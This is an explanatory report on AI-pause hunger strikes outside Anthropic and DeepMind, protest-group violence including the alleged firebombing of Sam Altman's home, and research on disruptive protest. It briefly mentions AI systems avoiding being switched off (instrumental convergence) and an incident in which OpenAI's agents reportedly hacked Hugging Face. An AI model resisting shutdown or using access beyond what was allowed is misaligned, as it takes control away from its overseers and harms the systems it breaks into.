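Reichstadter said he would fast indefinitely until Amodei agreed to meet him. The meeting and the explanation would have taken Amodei an afternoon, but granting the first demand would have meant giving up the company's main business. Reichstadter's public statement also urged managers, directors and employees to stop what he called "reckless actions". On a video call with Sheremet, he told the Bible story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

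Trazzi started his hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office on Friday 5 September, saying he was there to support Reichstadter. He called on DeepMind's people to do everything in their power to stop the race, but his specific demand was narrower. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind "will halt the development of frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced ones, if "all the other major AI companies" agreed to do the same.

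Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined Trazzi on Sunday 7 September. He made the same conditional demand and said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

PauseAI told its supporters that it was not behind the strikes and that the three men were acting on their own behalf. It said it was hard to know which tactics work best, but it had "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to do uncomfortable things to alert the public. It hoped the strikes would bring Hassabis and Amodei out to explain why they were still racing, and that ordinary people would act on their fear.

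Accounts conflict on when Trazzi stopped, but he announced it himself on Thursday 11 September, writing on X, "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues". He had fasted for about a week and had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to stop. The San Francisco Standard found the post while looking into Reichstadter's statement on 12 September that Trazzi had suspended his strike. Sheremet continued for a time but stopped before Reichstadter, who ended his fast after 30 days.

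Anthropic had not responded publicly by mid-September, and Amodei apparently never met Reichstadter. According to *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026), which invited people to a march, the company had moved further from what Reichstadter wanted by March 2026. Its responsible scaling policy, the rules it sets itself for handling more dangerous models, no longer included a promise to pause development. Futurism wrote that month that the hunger strike had failed to pause the development of Claude.

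In London, Trazzi said that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to offer support. He reportedly spoke with two sympathetic DeepMind employees. These accounts come from the strikers' side, and none describes an employee who changed what they were working on.

### Samin's criticism and Trazzi's reply

Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' fear of extinction, argued publicly with Trazzi during the strikes. He said he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. In his view, a hunger strike can be powerful when it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He thought these strikes fell short because AI companies would not realistically meet the demands of a few outsiders.

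He also doubted the value of the publicity. He wrote that American media rarely give hunger strikes wide coverage, and that people who don't already believe AI calls for such measures won't learn why from hearing that somebody has stopped eating. He thought the public needs to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why they think so, but a fast mainly shows that one person is very frightened. Samin called the strikes "vibe-protesting", meaning that the strikers were acting on a feeling that somebody ought to do something. He also thought that individuals should give weight to the wider movement's view of a strike, an argument related to the unilateralist's curse.

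Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he had not painted Hassabis as a villain. He was asking for one public statement, and he thought a company like DeepMind might well agree to it, given what Hassabis had already said about safety. He was also getting press attention, with two articles in Business Insider and three interviews in the previous 24 hours. He was confident that the DeepMind strike would do more good than harm, and offered to look back on it with Samin at the end of the year.

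Samin replied that a hunger strike is the wrong tool for anyone who doesn't want the target to look like a villain, because its force comes from the target's apparent willingness to let a person suffer. He also saw little value in the statement, because the other companies would almost certainly not stop unless the American government made them, so DeepMind's promise would never take effect. He suggested asking the companies to ask the government to stop everyone. Another participant defended the demand because DeepMind could easily agree to it, which would give campaigners a useful quotation.

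A participant who had spoken to Trazzi before he began raised an objection that applies even to a modest demand. If Trazzi was not willing to die, DeepMind could wait for him to stop. If he was willing, his death would deprive the movement of someone who could do more good alive, and DeepMind should still not give in. Sheremet planned to fast for one to three weeks, which made it fairly obvious that DeepMind could wait for him to stop. But the objection is to a fast used as a threat, and Trazzi was relying much more on publicity, on DeepMind's staff, and on the chance that other people would follow him.

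Trazzi (2026) followed up in January, as he had promised. *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* presents a 22-minute documentary that he called the best answer he could offer Samin. He cited coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from inside DeepMind, which is good evidence that the strike got attention. But Samin had said he would change his mind somewhat if a story with a good message went viral in the United States, and a list of outlets doesn't show what their readers took away.

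### Whether Hassabis met the demand

Less than two weeks after the documentary came out, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. Hassabis added that he had always dreamed that the companies would collaborate scientifically as human-level AI drew near.

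Stop the AI Race, the group through which Trazzi then organised marches, reminded people of the September demand, reported that Hassabis was now open to it, and concluded that "Public pressure works."

Hassabis came close to meeting the demand, since he accepted the condition in front of an audience and a journalist. But Trazzi had asked him to state that DeepMind *will* halt if the others agree, and Hassabis said only that he thought he would advocate a pause. Stop The AI Race noted that he named international coordination as a key bottleneck. By July the group was marching on Google again, and on OpenAI and Anthropic, to ask for a commitment. Trazzi explained that what chief executives say they expect to do is not a commitment, so he evidently did not count Hassabis's "I think so" as one.

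It is also hard to credit the hunger strike with Hassabis's answer. He said he was already on record about what he would like to see, and Amodei said something very similar at Davos. According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei told the audience that if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. Nobody had fasted for a conditional pause from Amodei, since Reichstadter's demands of Anthropic had no such condition. If both men were ready to say this, Hassabis would probably have said it without a hunger strike. The group was again inconsistent when it counted Hassabis's remark as a first step but asked Amodei to take his first step.

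The strike may still have made Chang's question more likely, since her wording is close to Trazzi's demand and the protest had been in the news. That would be a real but small effect, and nothing Hassabis or Chang said at Davos shows that it happened.

Samin and Trazzi were each partly right. Samin said that a strike needs a demand the target can grant, and the only movement came on the demand that was easiest to grant. Reichstadter's larger demands produced none. Trazzi was right that he could get roughly the statement he wanted from Hassabis without making him a villain. But Samin had also predicted that such a statement would have no practical effect, and so far it has had none. The companies have not all agreed to stop, so DeepMind has not had to act on it.

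Trazzi moved to lawful marches with the same demand. He expected about 140 people in March 2026, and Futurism counted nearly 200. A march carries much less medical risk than a fast and is open to people who would never fast. By September 2026, he wrote, both Amodei and Altman were advocating government intervention to pace the development of frontier AI, roughly what Samin had wanted protesters to ask of them a year earlier.

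### City Hall and Anthropic in 2026

Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. That month Trazzi called a march there to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. A hunger strike aimed at a public authority is closer to the cases in which Scanlan and colleagues found relative success. Officials answer to voters and can make rules that companies must obey. But San Francisco has no power over data centres elsewhere, so even a sympathetic mayor could do little to stop the training of new models.

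Callender, who is 22, started his strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the arrests on the day of the company's share sale. He announced eight conditions and said that he would stop if any one of them came true. They are, as TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) sets them out:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every one of its products.
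- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States.
- Callender concludes that he could achieve more through other work, for example on enhancing people's mental abilities.
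- Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health deteriorates past limits that he has set for himself.

Anthropic could meet the first two conditions by itself, but meeting the second would mean shutting down most of its business. The next two are up to governments. The other four let Callender stop without having won anything. They make the strike safer and more honest, but they weaken it as a threat because Anthropic knows he intends to stop before he dies.

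The warning label is closer to the just and grantable demand Samin described than anything Reichstadter asked for in 2025. Anthropic had already warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity, TechSpot noted. Callender wants it to warn its customers too, who number about 250 million according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). Warning investors but not users puts the company in an awkward position. Still, few companies would put those words on a product, and Anthropic could reply that it already publishes its views on the risks.

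Under the heading, Callender wants an explanation of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. He also wants users to learn how long researchers have discussed the risk of extinction, and to read about the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

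The coverage so far gives some support to Samin's worry that a hunger strike conveys the fear better than the reasons for it. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) explained instrumental convergence as AI accomplishing its goals in unanticipated ways, which omits the central idea that AIs with different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quoted Callender as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go 40 days or more to pressure the company. In a more serious distortion, the Ukrainian site InternetUA later reported that he wanted to avoid reaching 40 days to spare Anthropic bad publicity.

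Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender said that several Anthropic employees he spoke to were sympathetic, but that report is third-hand and he has reason to interpret their responses hopefully.

On 30 November, the eighth day of the strike, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to better secure its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and to align the model more closely with its makers' intentions. Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that the delay might be extended in January and that critics were questioning Anthropic's motives.

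Despite the timing, the evidence that Callender's protest led to the delay is weak. Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, more than two months before the protest began, and he gave other reasons for the delay. The six-week delay also met none of the eight conditions, and Callender continued the protest.

He was still on strike on 2 December, his tenth day, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. If Anthropic puts up the warning, he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

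### The medical danger and the people who copy it

Prolonged fasting can kill. The body uses up its fat and breaks down muscle, including the heart. Organs can fail, and brain and nerve damage can be permanent. Al Jazeera reported that Muraisi's memory declined and that she had muscle spasms, a possible sign of neurological damage. Umer Khalid, another British prisoner, needed intensive care after he began refusing fluids as well as food and his heart rate slowed dangerously, according to Trinidad Tribune's *Gravely ill pro-Palestine activist ends hunger, thirst strike in UK prison*. Ending a strike is also dangerous, because eating again after starvation can change body chemistry suddenly enough to stop the heart.

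No length of fast is safe for everyone. Trazzi had medics nearby willing to help and thought his fast was relatively safe, but he fainted within a week. The ten Irish prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 had fasted for between 46 and 73 days. If Callender goes on for 40 days or more, he will come within a week of the shortest of those fatal strikes, and he could suffer lasting harm long before then. His plan to stop when his health passes certain limits is better than no plan, but it relies partly on his own judgement, which starvation can impair.

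Some people who fear extinction think the risk of dying on hunger strike is worth taking. One participant in the 2025 exchange wrote that they would die to reduce the risk of extinction by quite a small percentage, and called the calculation trivial. With about eight billion people alive, a death that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average. If the death instead made the cause look unhinged and so raised the risk by the same amount, eight more lives would be lost on average. Nothing that has happened since September 2025 shows which effect a death would have. Another participant answered with a rule that nobody should trust a calculation in favour of their own death, because enough people have martyred themselves uselessly in the past.

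The strikes have spread from person to person. Trazzi said he would not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and Sheremet then joined Trazzi. Reichstadter coached Sheremet by video call on how to keep going. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had started worrying about AI roughly three months earlier, told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin her own fast. In 2026 Sky Parker joined Callender for a planned four days, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with him around a table of empty plates.

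Some of this is deliberate. Before he started, Trazzi told the participant who doubted his threat that if he did it, other people might too. One critic objected that a striker who hopes to recruit others may lead them into more danger than he accepts himself. The newcomers may be older or in worse health, and some may stay on strike longer to prove they are as committed as the first striker.

The most serious worry concerns people who are already suicidal. A participant in the 2025 exchange feared that they would use the danger of extinction to justify dying instead of getting help. Another commenter, on a different forum, thought Reichstadter's strike looked more like self-harm than protest and reported the post about it to the moderators, arguing that attention from fellow believers would encourage others to imitate the strike. A strike that depends on publicity can't easily avoid this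 problem, because coverage that might persuade strangers to take AI risk seriously also reaches people who may decide to stop eating.

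## Threats, violence and how protest groups respond

Two men with ties to the protest groups have been accused of threats or violence. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, vanished in November 2025 and was still missing in July 2026. After he disappeared, callers warned the San Francisco police that he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who had joined the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI, allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. He has pleaded not guilty.

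Stop AI argues that the danger of extinction is grave enough to justify breaking the law, and a member who accepts that may ask why it doesn't justify hurting someone. One reply is to ask whether violence would prevent the harm, as a juror could have asked about Kaufmyn's blockade. Killing a chief executive wouldn't prevent it, because the company would appoint another and its rivals would keep training models. Campaigners for a ban would also lose much of the public support they need. The other reply is that violence against people is wrong even when it works. Protest groups need this reply more, because an argument about effectiveness is unlikely to restrain someone who has lost patience with peaceful methods.

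Most people who fear extinction from AI stay far from violence. Pho describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures, which in this case were barricades and fasts.

### The rules and their limits

PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to remain non-violent and obey the law. It turns away signs with violent imagery and forbids exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take for a threat. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views. PauseAI also counts damage to property as violence.

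Stop AI can't require its members to obey the law, since they break it on purpose. It prohibits violence instead, which is a harder rule to enforce. PauseAI organisers can turn away anyone who proposes a crime, as Elmore did with Kirchner and Reichstadter, while Stop AI organisers have to listen to such proposals and judge who might go as far as violence. But PauseAI's stricter rule did not change what the two men wanted to do, and they later did it with Stop AI.

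### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

Kirchner was 27 and had worked as an electrical technician. He had publicly promised non-violence many times, and his friends say they believed him. They also say he was hot-headed and dogmatic, and that he struggled with his belief that superintelligence was close and would almost certainly kill everyone. He often talked about AI killing his sister. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, the activist who had considered a hunger strike herself, sometimes urged him to tone it down for the good of the group. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she could tell he was "really depressed" and wanted to help, but that he was "always very guarded".

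A quarrel over the group's message ended Kirchner's membership. Matthew Hall, its new leader, wanted to talk less about extinction. This apparently frustrated Kirchner, who stormed out of a planning meeting in November. According to Morgan, Kirchner later came back to ask for access to the group's money and, when he didn't get it, hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

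Stop AI said in a public statement that its members met Kirchner later the same day, and that he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. The group kept him away from the money, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and expelled him. Members were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November, and did not believe then that he had a weapon or the means to get one.

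The next day he missed the court hearing over the OpenAI blockades. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone behind, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone. The group contacted the police again and warned security staff at the major American AI companies.

WIRED reported that police received a 911 call shortly before 11 that morning about a man threatening to harm people near OpenAI's Mission Bay offices. On a recording of police radio traffic, a speaker names the suspect and says he may have bought weapons to attack other OpenAI sites. OpenAI's communications team told staff on Slack that the man had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", and posted three pictures of him. The company told employees to stay inside, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with its logo when they left. A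 senior member of the security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity". A few hours earlier, Kirchner had posted online that he was no longer part of Stop AI.

All the accounts agree that Kirchner fell out with the group, that it expelled him and that he disappeared. The evidence for the assault comes from Hall and Stop AI, although Morgan's report of an apology and the group's statement both suggest that Kirchner did not deny it. It is much less certain that he threatened OpenAI, and no attack followed. Goldman reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and Futurism, summarising The Atlantic, adds that callers mentioned high-powered weapons. But Stop AI, whose members had been in contact with him the night before, said it was unaware of any specific threat. He may have said more to one caller than to the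 rest of the group. A friend's fear of what he might do may also have become a report of a threat as it passed between the callers, the police and OpenAI.

The police were still searching for Kirchner in early December 2025. In July 2026, the ynet article *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026) described his disappearance as a mystery that the industry was watching closely. Kaufmyn and Sorgen both suspected at first that he had gone camping. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote that he hoped Kirchner was alive. Stop AI's statement said that Kirchner might be "a danger to himself or others", and the risk to himself is easy to overlook in accounts that focus on the office lockdown.

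Stop AI's leaders reported one of the group's founders to the police and warned his possible targets and the public. A City Journal essay argued that the wider movement's ideas had given a disaffected young man a moral reason for violence, but it credited the group with raising the alarm.

The statement's wording drew criticism. It ended with a message to Kirchner that, as far as the group knew, he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, said the slogan was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared an attack, and that Kirchner's work on AI had to be over. The commenter was right about the slogan, but the message to Kirchner is easier to defend, because someone who thinks he can still come back has more reason to call.

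Afterwards Stop AI tried to get better at noticing when its members were in trouble. Members of Extinction Rebellion, the climate group, mentored it in what they call "regenerative culture", meaning relationships built on mutual care. At its last public event of 2025, a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, members prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of AI company employees. By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders.

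Public expulsions offer limited reassurance in a group as small as Stop AI because outsiders can't easily tell who belongs to it. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter the year before, although Morgan wrote that Reichstadter left amid internal disputes. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, Reichstadter, whom nobody has accused of violence, spoke at Stop AI's press conference, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

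### The attack on Sam Altman's home

According to an FBI agent's sworn account in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns at about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

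Moreno-Gama was also carrying a three-part document. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". That part also listed what seemed to be the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The FBI says Moreno-Gama emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack.

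He faces state charges of attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm. The chief federal prosecutor for the Northern District of California said the government would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he was trying to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

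Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). By July the defence was describing his condition as acute psychosis, for which he was receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, a California procedure in which treatment can replace prosecution, but his lawyers were not pursuing it at that point. The judge set the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

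An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). If the allegations are true, the journey from Texas and the list of addresses support that description. They don't rule out psychosis, since a person can plan carefully while acting on a delusion.

It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his San Francisco hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. A housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but investigators took it seriously enough to consider one.

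### What the forums knew about him

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and his tone hardened over time. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

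PauseAI says that none of the 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but that moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. It says he had no role in the group and never attended an event. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is normal after a ban, then stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them.

Stop AI's contact with him was shorter. He joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Stop AI says this was several months before the attack.

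Both groups enforced their rules, which kept their forums clear of open incitement but could do little more. Someone who asks whether he may talk about violence is giving a warning sign, and a plain refusal sends him elsewhere to talk about it. Neither group describes anyone writing to him privately to ask what he meant. That would have been worth trying, although this is easier to see in hindsight, and volunteers who run public servers see plenty of odd messages.

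The groups could not have responded to Moreno-Gama as Stop AI did to Kirchner. Hall knew Kirchner's name and had heard him reject non-violence in person, and other members knew where he lived. PauseAI's moderators had only Moreno-Gama's alias and one ambiguous sentence, so even a worried moderator could have told the police very little.

### Other attacks

Barr (2026) reports in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days after the firebomb. The shots alone don't establish a motive, so they are weak evidence of a campaign against him. The motive is clearer in Indianapolis, where someone fired at a city councillor's home and left a note opposing data centres. קאהאן lists this attack alongside the one on Altman's home and reports that American security agencies are increasingly concerned about anti-AI groups.

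However, the Indianapolis note protested against data centre construction, whereas Moreno-Gama's alleged document was about extinction. Police and journalists who group both cases as anti-AI violence will overestimate how much of it comes from people who fear superintelligence.

### Who is responsible

The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, condemned the attack on Altman's home the day it happened. Its chief executive called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Some Silicon Valley figures nevertheless accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

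Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes a more careful version of this accusation. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but told Goldman that prominent people such as Yudkowsky can radicalise "anxious followers, looking for purpose" by repeatedly insisting that extinction is imminent, even without calling for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore urges activists to understand how soon extinction might come. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* draws a similar lesson from Kirchner's case.

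Both cases give Weiss-Blatt some support. Kirchner's friends link his distress directly to his belief that AI was about to kill his sister and everyone else. Moreno-Gama allegedly gave extinction as his reason in writing. His phrase "close to midnight" resembles the documentary's title, but that proves little, because midnight has stood for global catastrophe since atomic scientists created the Doomsday Clock in 1947.

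Research on radicalisation makes it hard to blame the ideas alone. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinion from radical action in *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), because the great majority of people with extreme opinions never act on them and some people who commit political violence have no strong ideology. Very many people have heard the warnings about superintelligence and almost none have attacked anybody, which suggests that the warnings aren't enough to make a person violent. This doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt, though, because the warnings could still push a very few vulnerable people into violence.

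*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) found a history of mental illness or personality disorder in almost a third of the 119 lone-actor terrorists it covered in the United States and Europe. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, the fear of extinction may have caused his crisis or only shaped what it was about, and two cases aren't enough to tell which.

Weiss-Blatt's argument suggests that protest groups should talk less about extinction, but Kirchner's case also shows a problem with that remedy. He broke with Stop AI when it began to do this. Softer language may keep newcomers from despair, but it came too late for him and seems to have made him angrier.

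People who sincerely expect a catastrophe cannot be asked to keep quiet about it because a listener might react badly, but they can be more careful about certainty and dates. Someone who believes that extinction is more than 99 per cent likely, or will come within three years, has little reason to wait for a treaty or an election. Those claims also have the least evidence behind them, so campaigners would lose little by dropping them. After Kirchner disappeared, Ellen told people to stop saying that AGI "may kill us all by 2027".

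Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, thinks critics are too quick to lump together extremists who want to destroy technology by force and campaign groups that want regulation or a pause. He says it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the campaign groups. PauseAI and Stop AI both fit his description of campaigners, although Stop AI's demands go well beyond a pause. Moreno-Gama's membership of two forums doesn't show that either group is extremist, because anyone could join.

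Lubrano also warns that ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment and, in a few cases, extreme behaviour. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections to machinery. An interviewee in The Verge did not excuse the attackers but hoped the attacks would be "a constructive wake up call" for companies and policymakers.

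The Luddites had already seen machines disrupt their lives, so their grievance was more like that of people living beside a new data centre than that of people who fear extinction from AI. A councillor can address the neighbours' complaint by changing a planning decision, but a fear of extinction is much harder to address. Kirchner was reportedly angry that his own group's efforts were not moving fast or far enough. Lubrano's advice is still sound as long as officials listen to lawful groups before anyone is attacked, because responding only afterwards teaches people that attacks work.

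Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made non-violent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI agrees, saying that without organised movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody urging restraint. Neither man's case supports this much. Kirchner organised non-violently for more than a year and reportedly gave up on it. Moreno-Gama found two groups that offered peaceful work and took up neither offer. But people whom a protest group has steered away from violence don't appear in police reports, so these two cases can't show how often organising prevents it.

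There is better evidence that groups can notice danger early. In nearly two-thirds of the cases Gill and colleagues studied, relatives or friends knew beforehand that the person intended to engage in terrorism or related activity. Members of a group have more people around them who might hear of such plans, but this helps only if those people are willing to report a friend, as Stop AI's members were. Moderators of a public server with thousands of users under aliases have much less chance to hear of a plan and report it.

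## What research on other movements says about disruptive protest

Stop AI expects blockades to win people over to its cause, and PauseAI expects them to put people off. Researchers have argued over the same question for years in climate, animal rights and civil rights protest, and their answers can look contradictory. Part of the reason is that they measure four different things:

- attention to the issue, such as news coverage or how often people think about it
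- opinion of the protesters
- support for the cause, meaning the change that the protesters want
- support for moderate groups that want something similar but use milder tactics

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for a change in support for a movement's moderate wing caused by its radical wing. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, a road blockade might make a driver angry at the protesters and slightly more supportive of a more moderate group such as Greenpeace, without changing how worried the driver is about the climate.

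### What Just Stop Oil changed

The best-documented case is Just Stop Oil, the group Stop AI modeled itself on. Just Stop Oil wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) tracks press coverage and public opinion from March 2022, when the group appeared, to March 2025, when it announced an end to its disruptive protests.

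Just Stop Oil was very good at getting press coverage. In April 2023 the climate group Extinction Rebellion held a London march with at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil got more coverage that month. The articles were mostly about the group itself, and only about 14 per cent mentioned oil and gas licences. Even in the fairly sympathetic *Guardian*, the share of articles that clearly stated the group's demand fell from 19 of 27 in April 2022 to 2 of 34 in June 2023. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people that July, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people (7 per cent) could say roughly what it wanted.

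Most people disliked Just Stop Oil, and only 16 per cent of the public viewed it favourably. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that climate change was an important issue, and concern about the climate barely changed between 2021 and 2025. Support for a ban on new licences fell in the summer of 2023 but had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the dip to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because mainly Conservative voters changed their minds and few people knew that the ban was Just Stop Oil's demand. That is plausible, but ministers also used the group's unpopularity to make their case, and one called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". It is unclear whether the government's arguments would have worked as well if the group had not been unpopular.

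The evidence on how disruptive protest affects support for moderate groups comes from November 2022, when Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, in *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, compared 1,415 people's answers to a YouGov survey just before and just after the blockade. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Markus Ostarek and three co-authors published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

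The effect is statistically solid but small. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 of a point more support, and average awareness rose by only about 0.2 of a point. If both figures use the survey's own scales, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for roughly a third of the tiny average rise in support. A United Nations climate summit took place during the same fortnight and may explain much of the rest. Greater awareness of the blockade was associated with slightly less support for climate policies, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

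Just Stop Oil's protests drew enormous attention, gave the group a bad reputation, did not change concern about the climate, and may have helped Friends of the Earth slightly. People who call the protests a success or a failure are usually judging them by only one of these effects.

### What disruption costs the protesters

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) provides the best-known evidence against disruption. It reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, with a plan set before data collection. Participants, who numbered 3,399 according to the psychology site Psyciencia, indicated how much they supported movements whose protests ranged from mild to extreme. Whether the cause was animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump or opposition to abortion, people supported the movement less when its members did things such as blocking highways or vandalising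 property. Support fell even among natural sympathisers, according to a press release about the research, *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020).

Feinberg and colleagues found that people who thought a protest action was immoral felt less connected to the movement, identified with it less and so supported it less. The same actions can also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions, which creates a dilemma for activists.

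Two of the three researchers also ran a later pair of experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). They had 1,116 people read about an invented animal rights group. Average support on a seven-point scale was 3.94 when the group held peaceful marches, and 2.99 when it blocked traffic, poured animal blood in the streets and in some cases advocated violence. That drop is about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for an experiment that only asks people to read something. Changing the group's aims had about twice as large an effect. Support was 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals.

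Researchers agree much less about how disruption affects the cause. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes a study in which Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain about climate protests, some peaceful and some involving blockades and spray paint. Disruption lowered people's opinion of the activists, but the researchers found no sign that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. In a German survey experiment, Joly and co-authors likewise found that people disliked obstruction, but it did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals.

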